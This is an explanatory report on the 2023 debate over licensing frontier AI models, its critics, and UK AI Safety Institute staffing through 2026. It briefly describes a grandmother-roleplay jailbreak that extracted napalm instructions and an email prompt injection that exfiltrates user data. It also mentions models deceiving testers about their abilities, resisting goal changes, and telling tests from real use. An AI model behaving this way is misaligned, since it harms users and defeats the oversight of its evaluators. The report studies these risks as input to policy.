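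The deployment safety problem is that developers can't make a model behave well in every situation. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways round this. Anderljung and Korinek cite a user who, in April 2023, got ChatGPT to provide instructions for making napalm by asking it to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. An attacker can also hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the attacker the user's private data.

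Often a request is harmless and only its context makes it dangerous. A propagandist may want the same help with a false story that a company wants with an announcement. The developer can't distinguish these uses by examining the model, and it can't design safeguards against an ability it doesn't know the model has.

The proliferation problem arises because a model is far cheaper to use than to create. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which kept almost everybody out, but many more people could afford to run one once they had it. The authors collected five examples of how fast abilities had spread:

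| Original | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Nvidia released it openly, and fake social media accounts used its faces | Immediate |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the weights online, against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers tried to imitate it for less than $600 with a model called Alpaca | About 3 months |
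| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed a stronger model, Gopher | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures | Researchers released a similar program, OpenFold | About 2 years |

LLaMA is the most worrying case. Meta required researchers to apply for the model's weights, but within a week anyone could download them. The other examples are weaker evidence that criminals would soon get hold of a dangerous model, because Gopher came from one of the richest AI laboratories in the world and Alpaca did not match the model it imitated. The authors admitted that the examples were not necessarily typical and that some of them might be harmless or even beneficial.

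They concluded from all three problems that developers and regulators have to act before a model is released. If a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, somebody has to look for them before release. If safeguards can fail, the developer has to know how much harm would follow. And if copies can't be recalled, a regulator that waits for harm will be too late. The risk of theft is a reason to act even earlier.

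The unexpected capabilities problem also means that tests before release will miss things. The authors quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of a model's abilities. They therefore wanted developers to keep testing models after release and to be able to withdraw them quickly.

### Standards and information

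The authors divided regulation into three "building blocks": setting safety standards, giving regulators information, and making developers comply. They wrote mostly with the United States in mind.

Standards would begin as good practices that companies tried out with academics and civil society. AI ethics and safety experts, researchers and consumer representatives would help refine these practices into national and international standards, some of which governments could later make compulsory. The EU has regulated products in a similar way since the 1980s. Its laws state broad requirements, and technical standards fill in the details.

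The authors conceded that nobody had a reliable and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so there was not much to standardise in 2023. They suggested that governments help by funding research, giving academics access to computing power, requiring outside checks on the AI systems governments bought, and developing test methods in fields such as defence and health care.

Regulators also needed to know what companies were building. Governments could start with a framework for voluntary disclosure. They could then order audits, protect employees who revealed safety problems, and require reports, as American law has required of listed companies since 1934. A government file describing the best AI models would attract thieves, so the authors wanted officials to collect only what they clearly needed and show it to few people.

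Governments could start work on standards and information immediately, without first settling how dangerous frontier AI was. The authors thought this would also help with the harms of existing systems.

### From self-regulation to licences

The authors described a series of increasingly strict options for compliance. The mildest was self-regulation, in which companies would agree to follow standards and perhaps pay an outside body to certify that they did. This could be set up quickly and would build expertise that a regulator could use later. But the authors expected it to be insufficient for frontier models, and probably for the best models already on the market.

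A government could instead make the standards compulsory and give a supervisory authority power to enforce them. The authority would need powers to demand documents, inspect premises and order audits. It could name offenders publicly, as financial regulators do in insider trading cases, or fine them. In extreme cases it could ban a company from the market. The paper's example was a company that ignored the regulator's repeated instructions and kept releasing models that helped cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage.

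That example alarmed some readers who feared human extinction from AI, because they thought even one violation might be too many. Bullock replied that no system could guarantee perfect compliance, and that the models of the time didn't require it.

The strictest option was licensing. The authors cited air travel, power generation, banking and drug manufacturing as industries where companies already need a licence or similar permission. In a footnote, they quoted Jason Matheny of RAND calling for "a licensing regime" and cited the Senate hearing of 16 May. They also cited an April 2023 survey in which 70 percent of Americans supported advance approval for certain AI systems, up from 52 percent in the January 2022 poll. The two polls may not have asked the same question, so the difference could exaggerate how far opinion moved.

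A licence could apply at either of two stages:

- A deployment licence would let a company release a model widely. To get it and keep it, the company would have to show that it met the safety standards. The authors compared this to medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing.
- A development licence would let a company train a model in the first place. It might require protection against theft, a register of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

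The authors saw several reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough. Someone might steal a model before the company applied for a licence. Companies also use models internally and show them to paid testers long before release, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. Some companies might never release a powerful model, and instead sell the inventions it helped them make. A development licence would cover all of these cases, and the regulator would learn early what companies were working on.

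Few industries need approval for research, but "Frontier AI Regulation" cites two precedents. In the United States, developers need a special certificate before they can test an experimental aircraft, and must fly it under special restrictions. The Federal Select Agent Program covers certain dangerous germs and toxins. Most people who hold them have to register with the government, go through security checks, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

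Both comparisons support the idea that research can endanger the public, but they are less helpful on how a regulator should decide. Officials can list the germs that people need permission to handle because scientists already know what those germs do. Nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained, and in 2023 the tests were too immature to establish this even afterwards. An AI regulator would have had nothing comparable to the clinical trials that drug regulators rely on.

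This may be why Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved licences for the riskiest activities, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They left open how strong the evidence would have to be and who would judge it. In the GovAI summary, they listed whether licensing was "both warranted and feasible right now" as an open question.

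The authors also thought that strict regulation would need preparation. Rules written too early could be hard to change as the technology developed, and could also burden safety research. A regulator without enough experts would depend on the companies it supervised. To reduce that risk, they suggested waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry, rotation of staff, and independent advice. They wanted governments to subsidise compliance for small firms, and noted that a licence could apply either to an activity or to a whole company.

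Howard, a computer scientist whom the authors thanked in the paper, criticized it four days after it appeared. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that strict licensing would concentrate power and probably do more harm than good. GovAI invited him to debate the paper in its webinar.

Six months later, Anderljung and Korinek went further than the joint paper had. Biden's executive order had by then required reports on the largest models, but they pointed out that it was unclear whether the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, even if the Commerce Department knew about it beforehand. For the riskiest systems, they suggested that companies might have to present a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a system did not pose unacceptable risks. Regulators would then look for weaknesses in it. The burden of proof would fall on the companies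 because they knew far more about the technology than officials did.

### From test results to release

The usefulness of a licence or a fine depends on the standard it enforces. The authors proposed four initial standards, under which developers would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the risk they found, and keep checking it after release.

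The risk assessment has two main parts. The first is a search for dangerous capabilities, which the authors took from "Model evaluation for extreme risks". The second is an assessment of controllability, or how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Testers might check whether the model makes things up, whether hostile users can get around its safeguards, or whether it can deceive its testers about its abilities. They might also study its internal workings. If they find that it keeps track of what a user believes and adjusts its answers to match, it may be able to manipulate people.

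An ability counts as dangerous only if it makes serious harm more likely than it would be without the model. If anyone can already find instructions for a weapon in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Better defences also make the same model less dangerous, for example if companies that make DNA to order get better at refusing suspicious requests.

Outside examiners need expertise, enough time, and access to the model in roughly the form users will get. The authors thought a superficial audit could be worse than none, because it might reassure people without good reason. They wanted examiners to publish their results or send them to a regulator, with due care for trade secrets and dangerous information.

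The results would place each model in one of four categories:

| Assessed risk | The authors' example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions from frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely, perhaps for 12 months |
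| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines, but without safeguards could predict which pathogens would escape them | Check who the users are, forbid some uses, restrict further training and monitor strictly |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | Do not release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

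Suppose a company wants to build a research assistant for biologists. Before the main training run, it tests smaller versions to try to predict what the full model will be able to do. It also tests copies saved during training. The finished model summarises papers very well but fails every test of original biological research. However, the testers aren't sure what it could do with better tools, so it falls into the second category.

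The company offers the model through its own website and keeps the weights private. Every three months it repeats a shorter version of the assessment. After six months, a customer connects the model to specialised biology software, and the combination is good at designing vaccines. Testers find that it can also predict changes that would let a virus escape a vaccine. The company moves the model to the third category, limits the biology functions to laboratories it has checked, and forbids customers to train the model further.

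Later an outside group finds a way around the new safeguards. If the company can't repair them with enough confidence, the model belongs in the fourth category and has to be withdrawn. The company can do that in an afternoon because every user depends on its servers. If it had published the weights at the start, reclassifying the model would have changed almost nothing.

The example shows how much the second category matters for open-weight models. It restricts only transfers to high-risk parties, but anyone can download public weights, so in practice a developer could not publish them. Because testing can rarely rule out every future improvement, a cautious developer might put most new leading models in this category. Open release would then usually have to wait until the monitoring period ended. The authors valued open models highly, and compared such a delay to keeping a software flaw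 secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

They also listed some stricter practices that might suit only frontier models. One was to avoid large jumps in capability by limiting each new model to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe. They proposed no particular multiple, but if it were four and that model had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the next could use up to 1.2 × 10^26. If better algorithms had meanwhile made each operation achieve twice as much, the limit would halve to 6 × 10^25.

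### Turning the definition into law

A court could not easily apply a definition based on how dangerous a model might turn out to be, so "Frontier AI Regulation" discusses in Appendix A how to write one precise enough for legislation. The definition should cover only models that there is good reason to think dangerous, and developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model is covered. These aims conflict because the best evidence of danger comes from testing the finished model.

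In the appendix, the authors examined the parts of the definition. An expert regulator could decide which capabilities were dangerous enough by keeping a list and revising it. The authors worried that the list would grow until it burdened ordinary AI development. Legislators might prevent this by telling the regulator what to consider, such as the likely scale and probability of the harm, but these would be difficult and contentious to estimate.

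The term "foundation model" was also vague. A model trained on a large part of the internet clearly qualified, and one trained on weather data didn't. For cases in between, a regulator could list particular designs or abilities that would bring a model within the law. The authors found none of these solutions fully satisfying.

That left the problem of predicting which planned models might turn out to be dangerous. The simplest answer was a compute threshold. The authors gave the example of 10^26 FLOP and estimated that this much compute would cost about $100 million or more, so any company that reached the threshold could probably afford to comply with the rules. Since better algorithms would make a fixed threshold outdated, they suggested lowering it by a formula tied to new models' scores on standard tests, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation.

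They also noticed a loophole. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights. Somebody else could then add another 5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, although neither had used enough compute to reach the threshold alone. To close the loophole, they proposed light requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount.

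Another approach was to exempt any new model likely to be less capable than the most capable one already known to be safe. The rules would cover fewer kinds of model as regulators learned more. But comparing models before training is difficult. A new model may use less compute and data than a safe one and still be more dangerous because its algorithm is better, and the details that would reveal this are trade secrets.

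The authors were more confident about which developers to exempt than which to regulate. They suggested initially exempting every model trained with less than roughly 10^26 FLOP, so that small companies and academics could be sure the rules did not apply to them. No training run known at the time had used that much compute, so the law would at first have covered no existing model.

### What the authors doubted

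The proposal assumed that frontier models would remain expensive. A government can supervise a few rich companies, but if millions of people could train a dangerous model, the authors thought that regulating use and strengthening society's defences might work better. They were also unsure how soon dangerous abilities would appear, how well anyone could identify risks in advance, and whether future AI would help attackers more than defenders.

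Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. The authors proposed regulating the models that people in a country could use, wherever the developer was based, so a company that wanted American or European customers would gain little by leaving. This works better for products sold to the public than for a model that a company trains abroad and keeps to itself, which development licences were meant to cover.

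The authors also worried about the power that regulation would create. Licences might strengthen the few companies that held them, so the authors wanted competition authorities to watch for abuse and governments to support wide access to low-risk systems. They had no worked-out answer to the risk that a government might misuse its control over AI for political ends. They also accepted that regulators would need the industry's expertise and might come to favour its interests. They advised governments to get detailed advice from academics and civil society before carrying out any of the proposals.

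Any regulation would slow innovation somewhat, but the authors tentatively expected the benefits to outweigh this. One reason was that companies building products on a frontier model would have fewer safety problems to solve if the model's developer had dealt with them first.

Anderljung and colleagues left out much of the practical detail, including which agency should regulate frontier AI, how new rules would fit with existing ones, and what an international agreement might contain. In the GovAI summary, they also asked whether making companies pay for the damage their models caused could in some cases replace regulation. Anderljung and Korinek later called liability an important tool, but thought that holding companies responsible for reckless releases would probably require new legislation.

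### The later versions

Anderljung and colleagues posted the fourth and last version on 7 November 2023, a week after Biden signed his executive order. They listed only small changes across the versions. In July they restored a missing footnote, corrected some affiliations and put the first six authors in alphabetical order, which moved Korinek ahead of Leung. In September they fixed typos. The abstract still presented licensing as one of several options.

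They listed no change to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it was very probably in the July text, almost four months before the executive order used the same number for its reporting rule. Officials could have taken it from the paper, but they could also have arrived at it themselves, because 10^26 was the first power of ten above the largest training runs of the time.

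## Objections to licensing frontier models, and the replies

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences only for the riskiest activities, but critics concentrated on licensing because it would give governments the most power over who builds AI. Some thought this power would be dangerous or useless, while others thought governments needed more of it than the proposal offered.

### Full access for a few companies

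Howard's critique began as a prerelease review of the paper. Leung and Anderljung gave him early versions, and Shavit helped him strengthen his objections.

He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen because nobody can make one that is incapable of harm. A developer that has to guarantee safety therefore can't release the model's weights and can only offer a restricted service, such as a chat window. The company's own staff still have the whole model and can retrain it for any purpose, study its internal workings and use it to build its successor, so their lead over everyone else grows.

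Howard argued that if AI stops improving, licensing is unnecessary but does limited damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he expected people to do almost anything to get the full models. Criminals and states would steal them, and rich companies would train their own, at a cost he put at about $100 million. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the licensed companies or on the licensing board, which he thought might become the most powerful group in the world, while everyone else would be limited to a chat window.

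He wanted governments to regulate uses instead. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it, but its developer generally would not. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments could also better protect places such as chemical laboratories. He argued that open-weight models would let far more experts look for threats.

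The authors listed concentrated power as a danger but gave it only one short paragraph. One of the lead authors later agreed that they should have discussed it more.

But Howard's alternative assumes that AI is more like the vote than like an atom bomb. By the same author's account, the panel at GovAI's webinar asked Howard whether he would still favour open release if an AI system turned out to be more like the bomb. He replied that AI is not like an atom bomb. He may be right, but his answer gives a government no guidance if he is wrong. Liability has a similar weakness, because nobody could pay compensation for a pandemic.

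Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. However, the company that trained the model is usually its first user, long before the public gets access, and rules for hospitals and banks wouldn't cover the company's own use.

His argument about concentration is strongest for open-weight models. By 2023, high training costs had already limited the leading models to a few companies without any licensing. Strict licensing would also protect those companies from competition from free models that were nearly as good.

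### Whether governments could enforce a licence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, shared Howard's worry about concentration but began with enforcement. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so a government would have to watch data centres for large training runs. As training gets cheaper, it would have to look for smaller and smaller runs, with more intrusive surveillance and more cooperation between countries. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

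They gave two examples of how cheap training was becoming. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, one of the best open-weight language models of the time, took 384 chips 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price they quoted.

The first example implies that costs halved about every 15 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. If costs halved every eight months, the same drop would take less than four and a half years.

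"A few years" is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay, but a delay of that length can also be an argument for licensing. Governments could use the time to screen DNA orders better, fix flaws in software and find out which models are harmless. Anderljung and colleagues expected the set of regulated models to change as society's defences improved. The delay is worth much less if governments waste it, or if a developer in another country releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

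Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licensing would weaken society's defences. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers use the same model to screen applications, they may all reject the same person. A few companies would also have a lot of influence over what people can say to chatbots and what opinions they hear from them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted a wide range of academics, companies and non-profits to build and test leading models.

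Licensing could worsen dependence on a few models, but it isn't the main cause, since by the critics' own account thousands of apps already relied on GPT-3.5 without any licensing law. Their comparison with computer security also faces Shevlane and Dafoe's objection that openness helps defenders less when no adequate defence exists.

### What drug approval requires

Supporters of licensing often compared frontier models to medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined how well the comparison holds. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, had written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He and Ezell used "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company has to run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

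The testing and the veto reinforce each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect by choice, so companies test more. They also have a reason to behave well, because their profits depend on getting the next drug approved. This could work for AI companies too, since they also depend heavily on their newest products. Other conditions are harder to reproduce:

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier models |
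|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule stays the same | Customers retrain a model or give it new tools, and nobody has settled when it becomes a new product |
| Known harms | Doctors know how to look for liver or heart damage | Some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| Knowledge of the tests | Companies register the drugs they study, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Companies do much of their testing privately and have reasons to share little |
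| Knowledge of the product | Insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments, so an illegal drug is hard to sell widely | Small or foreign developers may escape notice, although very large training runs are easier to detect |
| Safe failures | An abandoned drug sits on a shelf | A thief can run an abandoned model |

Carpenter and Ezell thought the biggest obstacles were enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks. Drug trials rely on large numbers of patients. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. To be equally confident that a model gives usable help with a weapon in fewer than one in ten million conversations, testers would need to run about 30 million typical conversations without seeing it happen. Even then, the result might not apply to terrorists, because their conversations aren't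 typical.

Testers can search for the worst behaviour, as red-teamers do, but they mostly find problems they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulation also has gaps. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

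Carpenter and Ezell also gave the best reply to their own objections when they pointed out that drug approval took most of a century to develop. Under a 1906 law, the American government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it could not block new ones. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Over that time, regulators learned from advances in statistics and clinical trials. AI regulators might similarly start with reporting rules and learn enough to design something stricter.

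Countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

The main problem with learning gradually is that a society might not recover from the worst accidents. Still, Carpenter and Ezell's plan is close to that of Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted to develop standards and collect information before deciding on licences. Their paper is a good argument against copying the FDA immediately and a much weaker one against preparing for approval later. It also came partly from within the same network, since Open Philanthropy supported the project and Anderljung gave feedback.

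### Rules that miss the harm

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what people want. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, applied the idea to laws in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They described two ways a rule can go wrong: it may fail to reduce the harm it is meant to reduce (vertical misalignment), or it may advance one public goal at the expense of another (horizontal misalignment).

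They used biological weapons as an example of the first. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and explained how someone might make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They suggested that governments might achieve more by investigating laboratories outside an industry group that screens DNA orders.

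Licensing could also conflict with other goals. If it keeps models closed, fewer outsiders can look for bias and security flaws. It may also be too expensive for small companies. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million.

Licensing also raised practical difficulties. A foundation model has no single use that a safety test could imitate, as a crash test imitates a real accident. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA already faced this problem with medical devices that use AI, of which it had approved more than 500 by October 2022. It was considering approving some future changes in advance.

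Anderljung and colleagues agreed with part of this objection. They also wanted DNA companies to screen orders, and they counted an ability as dangerous only if it added to what people could do without the model. But screening DNA does nothing about cyber attacks or dangers nobody has listed yet, so a government may need both kinds of rule.

Instead of licences, Guha and colleagues preferred reporting of harmful incidents and outside audits under an official supervisor. They opposed a new AI agency because at least eight agencies already had some authority over AI. Incident reports are fairly cheap and can reveal problems nobody predicted. But they work best for harms that start small and happen repeatedly, which is a serious limitation if the main worry is a single catastrophe.

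### The complaint that the proposal was too weak

Some readers who feared human extinction wanted much stricter rules. One had expected agreement on something stronger after reading the spring 2023 expert survey and "Model evaluation for extreme risks", and told Anderljung and colleagues so. This reader wanted government auditors to check training runs in progress and stop any that broke the rules, so that a company could lose its licence halfway through a run.

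Bullock replied that a development licence might involve oversight by an agency, though he accepted that the paper hadn't emphasised this. The reader answered that the paper presented oversight as a way for regulators to learn and keep the rules up to date. That is a fair reading, as the passage on development licences doesn't describe auditors halting a training run.

Anderljung replied that having a broad group of authors was worth accepting some weaker recommendations. This explains why the paper is cautious, but it doesn't settle whether the paper's measures would prevent a disaster.

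No revision could have satisfied both this reader and Howard, because auditors who can halt training runs have the kind of power Howard feared. Whether that power is worth creating depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, which the authors were unsure about.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Several of these objections arise because it is hard to say what a model can do or when an update turns it into a new one. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan tried to avoid the problem by proposing rules for any company that spends enough on AI research.

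They thought AI companies had more in common with banks than with drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer usually can't make it more dangerous, but a bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI company's later decisions can also affect the safety of its products, so they wanted regulators to look at the whole company.

Such rules could cover risks that don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might run dozens of small models together and get a system as dangerous as one large model.

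A company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, and would report major decisions in between, so it would be unnecessary to decide what counts as a new model. This approach handles frequent updates well. It also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which a law would do if it covered only models already known to have them.

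But choosing to regulate companies doesn't settle whether to license them. Ball and Ramakrishnan said that regulating companies was compatible with anything from public disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences used in the nuclear industry.

A company might try to stay below the spending limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought courts could deal with this, since they already do so in banking and bankruptcy cases, and attempts would be obvious in such a small industry.

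They were more worried that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and admitted they had no very good answer. Strict limits on who could possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They recommended investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about enforcement applies to this scheme too, because a rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year doesn't affect someone who downloads a model for free.

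### The 2023 premises in 2025 and 2026

The two sides had made different assumptions about how AI would develop, and later events provide some evidence about who was right.

Anderljung and colleagues assumed that frontier models would remain expensive. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions, and only five to ten American companies were producing them. This supports Anderljung and colleagues' position, because a regulator would still have had only a few companies to supervise. The higher cost also makes it seem less realistic that gamers could pool their computers to train rival models, as Howard suggested.

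Narayanan and Kapoor were right that any given ability would soon become cheaper. Only a few months after o1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model that matched it in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1. R1 adopted o1's method of reasoning at length before answering. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading released models by some months.

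Such a short lag favours the critics on enforcement, because an American regulator could forbid companies to offer a Chinese model but would struggle to stop people from downloading one. It also confirms what Anderljung and colleagues said about how quickly abilities spread, though a national licence would do less about that problem than they hoped.

**Dangerous capabilities.** Guha and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia was a good argument about the chatbots of 2023, but it became less reassuring in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had dangerous knowledge about weapons. This moderately supports Anderljung and colleagues, who had expected the danger to come from later models, though it doesn't prove that the model could have helped someone build a weapon.

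The evidence that models might escape human control was more disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disagreed about whether models would do this outside the laboratory.

Howard advised governments not to hurry, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1 percent. By mid-2025 the leading developers were trying to automate much of AI research. That estimate now looks far too low, which strengthens the case for starting to build a regulatory system in 2023.

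The evidence on foresight is mixed. Anthropic identified the possible danger of Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. This supports testing before release, but it also shows that a company may do such testing without a licence.

Many observers expected OpenAI's next leading model after GPT-4 to improve by being much larger, but o1's improvement came from other sources. That supports Anderljung and colleagues' claim that progress is hard to predict, but it counts against rules that rely on the size of a training run. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which supports Carpenter and Ezell, because a licensing authority would have less reason to trust a good test result.

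## Oxford alumni in the UK taskforce and AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

The British government was building a team to test frontier models while researchers argued about licences. It needed no new law because the leading AI companies had agreed to give officials access. The team grew into the state testing body that the 2023 agenda called for, and one of its senior staff had helped to found GovAI.

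### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to make AI safer and help Britain profit from it. In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on AI, as its chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put more weight on safety. The taskforce would research the risks before an international summit that autumn and contribute to shared safety standards. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, so Hogarth could make decisions quickly and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

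The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the taskforce to a meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled the executives saying that even they were surprised by the pace of development. The meeting took place in May, a month after the government had committed the money, so it explains the taskforce's turn towards safety better than its creation. On this account, the companies influenced that turn more than anyone at Oxford did.

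Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic. The terms of his appointment required him to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models, and he sold his Anthropic stake after he joined.

In September the taskforce changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name is weak evidence of the influence of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had come out two months earlier, because four AI companies had also founded a "Frontier Model Forum" in July.

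The government had very little expertise in frontier AI at first. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that Hogarth had found just one frontier AI researcher in the science department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to work there. Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in the field, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October.

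On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to an international review of the science. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but set no binding rules. Eleven of the countries also agreed with the leading companies on a plan for testing new models.

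The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 100 by 2026. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026) reports that the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. Burnham moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

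### Jade Leung

Leung wrote a doctoral thesis on AI governance at Oxford. GovAI's *Jade Leung* says she helped found and lead the centre as head of research and partnerships, while it was still part of FHI. She spent almost three years in that job before moving to OpenAI in 2021, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*. At OpenAI she became governance lead and worked on frontier regulation, international governance and safety procedures for future models. She was still there when she became one of the six lead authors of the July 2023 paper.

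Leung joined the British taskforce in October 2023, three months after the paper came out. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced her arrival in its second progress report, where it described her work at OpenAI and recommended her thesis to readers with "interest and energy to spare". The report didn't mention GovAI. The taskforce may have wanted her mainly because she knew how a leading AI company worked, which few people in government knew.

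Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she played a leading role in setting up the institute and building its technical research. In August 2025 she also became Keir Starmer's adviser on AI, replacing the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) reports that she divided her time between Downing Street and the institute.

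The adviser's job covered much more than safety. Starmer's government wanted her to help Britain benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later thanked her for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for the "AI Growth Zones" set up around the country. Neither has much to do with the 2023 agenda, so her rank is a poor measure of how much of that agenda the government accepted.

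Leung kept both jobs for only about two months after Burnham took office. On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from them at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce, a new unit that mostly promotes the use of AI in public services and the economy. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

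### Other people with Oxford connections

Markus Anderljung worked in the British government before Leung did, but official pages record no post for him at the institute. He was on secondment to the Cabinet Office for much of 2022. Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung* gives his title there as senior policy specialist. The March 2023 white paper still contained no special rules for large language models, so if he had pressed for them inside government, he had not yet succeeded. But the secondment may have helped GovAI later, since he had learned how Whitehall made AI policy and met some of the people who made it.

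Divya Siddarth, another co-author of the July paper, joined the taskforce on secondment in September 2023 to help develop tests of AI's effects on society. She came from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit she had co-founded, and was not on GovAI's staff. The taskforce also planned to work with the RAND team of Jeff Alstott, who had sent a licensing proposal to congressional staff that spring.

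Two of the institute's research directors were Oxford professors. Yarin Gal leads a machine-learning group at the university and kept his post there when he joined the taskforce. Chris Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist, and Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that he would lead the work on AI's effects on society. Neither came from GovAI or FHI's governance team, and neither co-wrote the July paper.

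Official pages and news reports name at least nine people who have held the body's most senior posts:

| Name | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Technology investor |
| Ollie Ilott | Director, 2023 to 2025 | Civil servant who ran the prime minister's domestic private office |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair | GovAI and OpenAI |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford machine-learning researcher |
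| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford neuroscientist |
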